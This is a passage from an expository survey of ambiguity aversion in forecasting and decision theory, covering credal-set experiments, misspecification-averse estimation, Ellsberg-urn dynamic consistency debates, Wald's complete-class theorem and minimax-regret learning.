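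Löhr and colleagues tested the credal method in a simulated hospital that could send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurred a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one incurred a loss of 8. Only about six of the roughly 120 septic patients with unusual symptoms appeared in the training data. A neutral learner that relied on the network's probabilities had a mean loss of 1.63 and an average loss of 10.2 over the worst cases. The credal method lowered the average over the worst cases to 6.7 but raised the mean to 1.97. Applying the same cautious rule to the network's single distribution also reduced the worst losses, but it admitted almost everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean. When the training data included 30 unusual septic patients, the neutral learner's average over the worst cases fell to 7.4, and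 a rival method that built its sets from several networks slightly outperformed the credal method, with 6.4 against 6.5.

In a second simulation, a car could take a short road through three hazardous places, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a safe detour. With α = 0.15, after k earlier passes through a hazard without a crash, the credal set for its crash probability extended up to 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 0.85 after one pass, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The credal driver always took the detour and never crashed. A driver with the same dislike of large losses but a single estimated distribution used the short road until the data contained enough crashes.

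A driver who maximised average reward crashed on about 27% of trips. She took the short road, which has the higher expected reward (20.4 against 14) even for someone who knows the crash probability exactly, so her crashes are not evidence that she trusted the wrong distribution. She and the credal driver also differ in how much they dislike crashes. A fair comparison is between the credal driver and one who dislikes crashes equally but trusts a single estimate, and in that comparison the credal set does account for the difference in results.

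On corrupted medical images, the method's log loss over the worst cases was never higher than its competitors' at any level of corruption, and its lead grew as the corruption got worse. The lead grew much less with a loss that can't exceed 2. The method relies on the network to represent unfamiliar cases as unfamiliar, and it can't detect a change in the outcomes of familiar ones. If central flats suddenly began to stand empty, there would still be plenty of evidence about them, so the sets would stay narrow. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether one can prove anything about how often the sets contain the truth. α also remains a matter of judgement, and was 0.15 for the car and 0.95 for the hospital.

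### Distrusting part of a model

Economists often trust some implications of a model more than others. Andrews, Li and Shang ask in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026, current version April) how someone in this position should estimate a quantity such as a treatment's average effect. Their running example is a trial conducted by two teams, only one of which the researcher trusts to have followed the protocol. The true effect is well defined even if the data are misleading about it.

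The researcher supplies a model Q_θ, which gives a distribution of the data for each parameter value θ, a list of averages that she trusts the model to get right, and a number λ. She then judges an estimator by

max_θ max_P {E_P[loss] − λ KL(P‖Q_θ)},

where P ranges over the data distributions that agree with the model on the trusted averages. This is the penalised form of DRO with a hard constraint added, and a smaller λ means more aversion. What comes out is an estimator that is optimal in large samples.

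With squared error, if she trusts nothing in particular, or only the means of her chosen averages, the best estimator is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the data most probable. Someone with complete faith in the model would use the same estimator. Without constraints, the worst-case problem is equivalent to trusting the model and replacing the loss by exp(loss/λ). This penalises large errors much more heavily but treats errors in either direction alike. In large samples, the errors of maximum likelihood follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so moving the estimate either way would increase the expected loss. Much as with DRO over individual cases, a general distrust of the distribution therefore needn't change the choice of estimator.

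Her distrust starts to matter when she can also vouch for the variances and covariances of the trusted averages. The best estimator then starts from the maximum likelihood estimate and corrects it in proportion to how badly the fitted model misses those averages. In the trial, she would use the trusted team's data to correct an estimate that pools both teams. Economists often discard the rest of the model and estimate from the trusted averages alone. Andrews and colleagues show that this is optimal only in the limit of extreme aversion.

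A researcher who can't settle on λ can look for an estimator that does reasonably well at every value. In a one-parameter case where the estimator that uses only the trusted average has twice the variance of maximum likelihood, simple rules kept the worst-case criterion within about 1.5 times the best achievable for each λ. One of these rules ignores small disagreements between the two estimates and adjusts for large ones.

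The evidence consists of theorems and numerical calculations, not tests on shifted data, and the theory mainly covers small departures from the model. For independent observations, the Kullback–Leibler penalty adds up across the sample, so with λ fixed, the distortion the opponent can make per observation usually shrinks as n grows. The agency's expansion is a much larger shift. Moving from 5% suburban flats to 50% carries a penalty of 0.83λ per flat, or about 830λ for a sample of 1,000.

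## Whether ambiguity neutrality is a mistake

Andrews and colleagues assume that the researcher distrusts her model and work out what she should do about it. Decision theorists disagree on the separate question of whether a forecaster should be averse to ambiguity at all.

### Acting on a distribution and believing it

Bariletto and Ho object to treating a partly subjective predictive distribution like known odds, and they credit economists with working out this objection. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) open *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* with a couple, John and Lisa, who want to know their chances of heart disease before they buy insurance. Both are 70, smoke, and have the same blood pressure and cholesterol. They enter these details into several online risk calculators and get different answers. An ambiguity-neutral buyer would average the answers, giving more weight to the sites she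 trusts more, and would pay as much for the insurance as if one reliable study had produced the average.

But she wouldn't behave in every respect as if she knew the odds. The two landlords both expect a flat to stand empty with probability 0.48, but only one is certain of that figure. Suppose someone offers to tell them, before they forecast, whether the local employer will expand (making the probability 0.08) or close (making it 0.88). The news wouldn't change the certain landlord's forecast, so her expected loss under absolute error would stay at 0.48. The unsure landlord could forecast 0 if the employer expands and 1 if it closes, which would cut her expected loss to 0.10. Even learning whether one more flat stood empty would cut it to 0.18.

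An ambiguity-neutral person can know that her distribution is a guess and still pay a lot to improve it. Neutrality only commits her to ignoring her doubts when she has to choose and can't learn any more. Someone certain of the empirical distribution p_n would pay nothing for more data, and hardly anyone who fits models by ERM behaves like that.

### Plans that an averse person would reverse

The main argument for neutrality is that aversion leads to strange behaviour when a choice unfolds over time. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, collected the best-known cases. It uses an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win 10 on black than on red, but would rather win 10 on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".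 Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this combination, because adding the same prize for yellow to both bets should not change which one is preferred.

Suppose a maxmin person considers every split of the 80 balls possible. They must bet on red or black, and they also win 10 if the ball is yellow, whichever colour they bet on. Prizes are in units of utility.

| Bet | Worst case before the draw | Worst case once she knows the ball isn't yellow |
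|---|---|---|
| Red | 6.67 | 0 |
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Before the draw she plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up a known two thirds of the balls. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she loses this hedge and switches to black. An ambiguity-neutral person who gives red a probability of q prefers red to black exactly when q is above 1/3, both before and after learning this.

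If the averse person doesn't foresee her switch, she may pay a small fee for a chance to carry out the plan. She then switches and ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when she could have had the same bet for free. If she does foresee it, she would rather bet without hearing the news, and would give up as much as 3.33 to do so.

She could also force herself to stick to the plan, but then her bet depends on costs that no longer matter. Suppose the prize for yellow is optional and costs S. At S = 3 she buys it, and bets on red if the ball turns out not to be yellow. At S = 4 she doesn't buy it, and bets on black if the ball turns out not to be yellow. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way of updating that supports such plans. Under their rule, if she has bought the prize and learns that the ball isn't yellow, she discards every composition of the urn with fewer than 20 red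 balls. If she hasn't bought the prize and learns the same thing, she keeps all the compositions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that such beliefs respond to something other than evidence.

*Economics and Philosophy* invited specialists to reply. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts all the examples but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. He points out that the sure-thing principle is equivalent to two conditions together: judging options only by what can still happen, and carrying out one's plans. Anyone who wants to allow every form of ambiguity aversion must give up one of them. He rejects naive planning because it leads to dominated choices, and prefers the person who foresees that she will switch.

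On his account, she pays to avoid the news in the example because getting it would mean losing control over her later choice, not because she dislikes information as such. If she could bind herself to a plan beforehand, news could never harm her, since her plan could ignore it. Siniscalchi gives a variant in which news is useful. Without it, she can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and the better of the two worst cases is 3.33. With news and a binding plan, she could bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, which raises the worst case to 6.67. Without the binding plan, she would switch to black again, so the news would be worth nothing to her.

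Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is guarding against a craving she can't reason away, whereas someone who dislikes what her model of an urn leads her to do can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that we should only discuss preferences that a person still holds after thinking them through. If she has seen the examples and isn't embarrassed, he says, calling her irrational merely expresses the critics' taste.

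This shows that she is not incoherent, but she would still pay a third of the prize to avoid accurate news, and an ambiguity-neutral person wouldn't. A forecaster who fits θ once to a fixed sample has no later stage at which she could reverse a plan. The problem is more serious for someone who retrains as data arrive or has to decide whether to buy more data.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that the usual Ellsberg choices feel right because people carry a sensible habit from ordinary life into experiments where nobody can rig the draw. A stranger who offers a bet on his own urn may have chosen what is in it, so it makes sense to avoid unknown odds. Kuhn and colleagues see support for worst-case criteria in brain studies and in an experiment where rhesus macaques avoided ambiguous gambles for juice. Such findings confirm that the preference is widespread, which neither side denies, but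 a widespread preference can still be a mistake, as it is when people let sunk costs influence their decisions.

### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald proved a result in the 1940s that seems to favour neutrality more directly. A decision rule assigns a choice to every possible sample. In each state of the world, the rule's expected loss is its average loss over the samples that state could produce. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Nobody has a good reason to use a dominated rule when the better one is available.

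According to Wald's complete-class theorem, every undominated rule minimises expected loss averaged over the states under some prior. In its simplest form, the theorem requires finitely many states, losses that are bounded below, the option of choosing between rules at random, and a set of achievable losses that includes its own boundary. With two states, we can prove this by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two states. Because rules can be mixed at random, the points form a convex set. An undominated rule lies on the lower left edge of this set, where we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights that the prior puts on the two states. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for a prior with positive weight on every state is undominated.

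With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions or a weaker conclusion. The average of a normal sample is an undominated estimate of an unknown mean under squared error, but it isn't optimal for any prior with a total mass of 1, only for a limit of such priors. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that the averages are dominated when there are three or more means to estimate, because other estimates have a lower expected total squared error whatever the means are. He and Willard James later gave a simple example that shrinks the averages towards zero.

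Wald's theorem gives neutrality less support than it seems to, because the prior need not be anyone's belief. Suppose a maxmin landlord thinks the probability of a flat standing empty is either 0.08 or 0.88. Under squared error she forecasts 0.5, as does a neutral landlord who gives the 0.88 scenario a probability of 0.525. The maxmin landlord's forecast is therefore undominated, and she can keep it even if she considers the two scenarios equally likely. Wald used the minimax criterion and saw the prior mainly as a mathematical tool. His theorem rules out behaviour that no prior could justify, but it doesn't settle whether a person should act on the prior she actually holds.

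### Beliefs without grounds

*Economics and Philosophy* also published a reply in 2009, "Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?", by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. They think it isn't, because we want a rational person to have reasons for her beliefs as well as to be consistent. When she has no information favouring one prior over another, picking one is arbitrary, and they consider it more rational to admit this than to pretend to a belief. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, likewise argues that rationality doesn't imply Bayesianism.

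In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein partly concede this, accepting that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. But an ambiguity-averse person needs grounds for her beliefs too. If she can't say why the chance of red is 1/3, she may also be unable to say why it lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

Sometimes the data support a range but no particular point within it. Charles Manski has studied such cases for decades, and they motivate his objection to what he calls as-if optimisation, which is estimating the true state and then doing what would be best if the estimate were exactly right. Plain ERM is an example, with p_n as the estimate. In 2021 Manski proposed returning to Wald's approach, which judges every decision rule by how it performs across all the states one considers possible. He favours the rule with the lowest maximum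 regret, where regret is the loss in excess of that from the best choice for a given state.

Suppose a landlord surveys the owners of a great many flats. Half of them reply, and 30% of their flats stood empty. If she assumes the other half is similar, she estimates p at 0.30 and forecasts 0 under absolute error. But if none of the missing flats stood empty, p is 0.15, and if all of them did, it is 0.65. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow this range.

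| Forecast | Criterion | Risk if p = 0.15 | Risk if p = 0.65 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As-if optimisation | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | Minimax regret | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Manski doesn't condemn every as-if rule, since some do well when judged across all the states. For instance, Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that if a trial gives two treatments to equal numbers of patients, and each patient either recovers or doesn't, picking the treatment with more recoveries minimises maximum regret.

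A neutral forecaster is not necessarily an as-if optimiser either. She would form an opinion about the missing flats, and forecast 0 if she expected fewer than 70% of them to have stood empty and 1 if she expected more. Manski's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to plain ERM than to neutrality. The objection from Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler is more troubling for her, because she can't defend the opinion that decides her forecast, and no number of further replies from the same kind of owner will correct it. With complete replies, the data would soon outweigh almost any prior, and the prior's origin would matter much less.

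Another objection is that every model the forecaster considers may be wrong. In 2016 Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci distinguished doubt about which model on a list is right from doubt about whether the list contains a right one. A belief Q over the list can represent only the first kind of doubt, and Wald's guarantee also covers only the states on the list. A Dirichlet process prior partly answers this objection because it spreads over distributions of almost any shape. But it still assumes that all the data, past and future, come from one unchanging distribution, and the letting agency's expansion broke that assumption.

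The neutral forecaster can add the expansion to her list once she has thought of it, but she can't assign a probability to a change she hasn't imagined. Savage was aware of this difficulty, and he thought it absurd to apply his theory to all of life at once and recommended it for small, well-defined problems. An ambiguity-averse forecaster also has to imagine something about the change, or her ambiguity set may not cover it.

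### The price of robustness

An ambiguity-averse forecaster chooses a set of distributions instead of a single prior, but her decision can be just as sensitive to that choice. In the survey example, suppose she puts an upper limit on the share of missing flats that stood empty. With a limit of 69%, p is certainly below 0.5 and the maxmin forecast is 0. With a limit of 71%, p might be slightly above 0.5, and the maxmin forecast jumps to 0.5, while the minimax-regret forecast rises only to about 0.01.

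A worst case may also be very implausible. Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a response to this problem in robust optimisation, an older method that guards against the worst value of each unknown quantity and treats all the values in a set alike. DRO's worst case is often less extreme, but the method still doesn't account for how plausible the worst distribution is compared with the others in its set.

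Minimax regret is less extreme because it doesn't count losses that no choice could have avoided. Oddly, though, adding an option that the decision-maker doesn't take can change her choice between the others. Suppose p may lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75 and the landlord can forecast only 0 or 0.5. Her highest regret is 0.25 if she forecasts 0 and 0.35 if she forecasts 0.5, so she forecasts 0. If she may also forecast 1, the highest regret of forecasting 0 rises to 0.50, because forecasting 1 would do much better when p is 0.75, and she switches to 0.5.

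Al-Najjar and Weinstein exempt minimax regret from their critique. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with them that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He suggests that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. He defends the dependence on context, arguing that robust choice may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

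Che, Li and Luo (2026) calculate how much a learner loses through such robustness in *Learning Against Nature*. Suppose the landlord thinks the employer is equally likely to close or expand, and hears n independent reports about its plans. Each report has the same unknown probability π of being right, and π is at least 1/2. She must choose in advance what she will believe after every possible set of reports. Her regret is the squared difference between her belief and that of an oracle who knows π, averaged over the reports she might hear.

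A maxmin landlord would prepare for π = 1/2 and ignore the reports, even if a thousand of them agreed. Che and colleagues use minimax regret to avoid this. With a single report, the opponent does best by setting π to 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the landlord believes the report with probability 0.75. With two reports, the opponent lowers the probability that π = 1 to about 0.41, and the landlord believes the reports with probability 0.79 if they agree.

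A neutral landlord who considers every π from 1/2 to 1 equally likely would also say 0.75 after one report, but 0.875 after two that agree. With two reports, her highest regret is 0.070, compared with 0.043 for the robust landlord. As we would expect from Wald's theorem, a neutral person who took the opponent's mixture as her prior would reach the robust landlord's beliefs. But this prior changes with the number of reports, and an ordinary opinion about informants wouldn't depend on how many she planned to consult.

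For large n, the opponent's best strategy is to mix worthless reports with slightly informative ones, for which π = 1/2 + c/√n for some constant c. Correct reports then outnumber false ones by 2c√n on average, while chance moves this margin up or down by about √n. More reports don't make the signal clearer, because the opponent weakens each one to compensate, so the highest regret never falls to zero. Che and colleagues prove that the opponent must use this rate for any finite set of signals and for a broad class of regret measures that includes the squared difference.

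If π is fixed and above 1/2, the robust landlord eventually learns the truth, but slowly. Her error shrinks like e^(−C√n), where C is a constant, whereas the oracle's shrinks exponentially in n. If both had an error of 1% after 100 reports, then after 400 the robust landlord's would be about 1 in 10,000 and the oracle's about 1 in 100 million. In large samples she always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports, because she is guarding against reports that are barely better than guesses.

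The neutral landlord with the uniform prior doesn't know π either, but her error also shrinks exponentially in n, though more slowly than the oracle's. So the robust landlord's slower rate is due to her criterion, and it would persist even with very good informants. But her regret is lower than the neutral landlord's if the informants are nearly worthless. Whether this justifies the slower rate depends on how likely she thinks such informants are, which minimax regret doesn't take into account.
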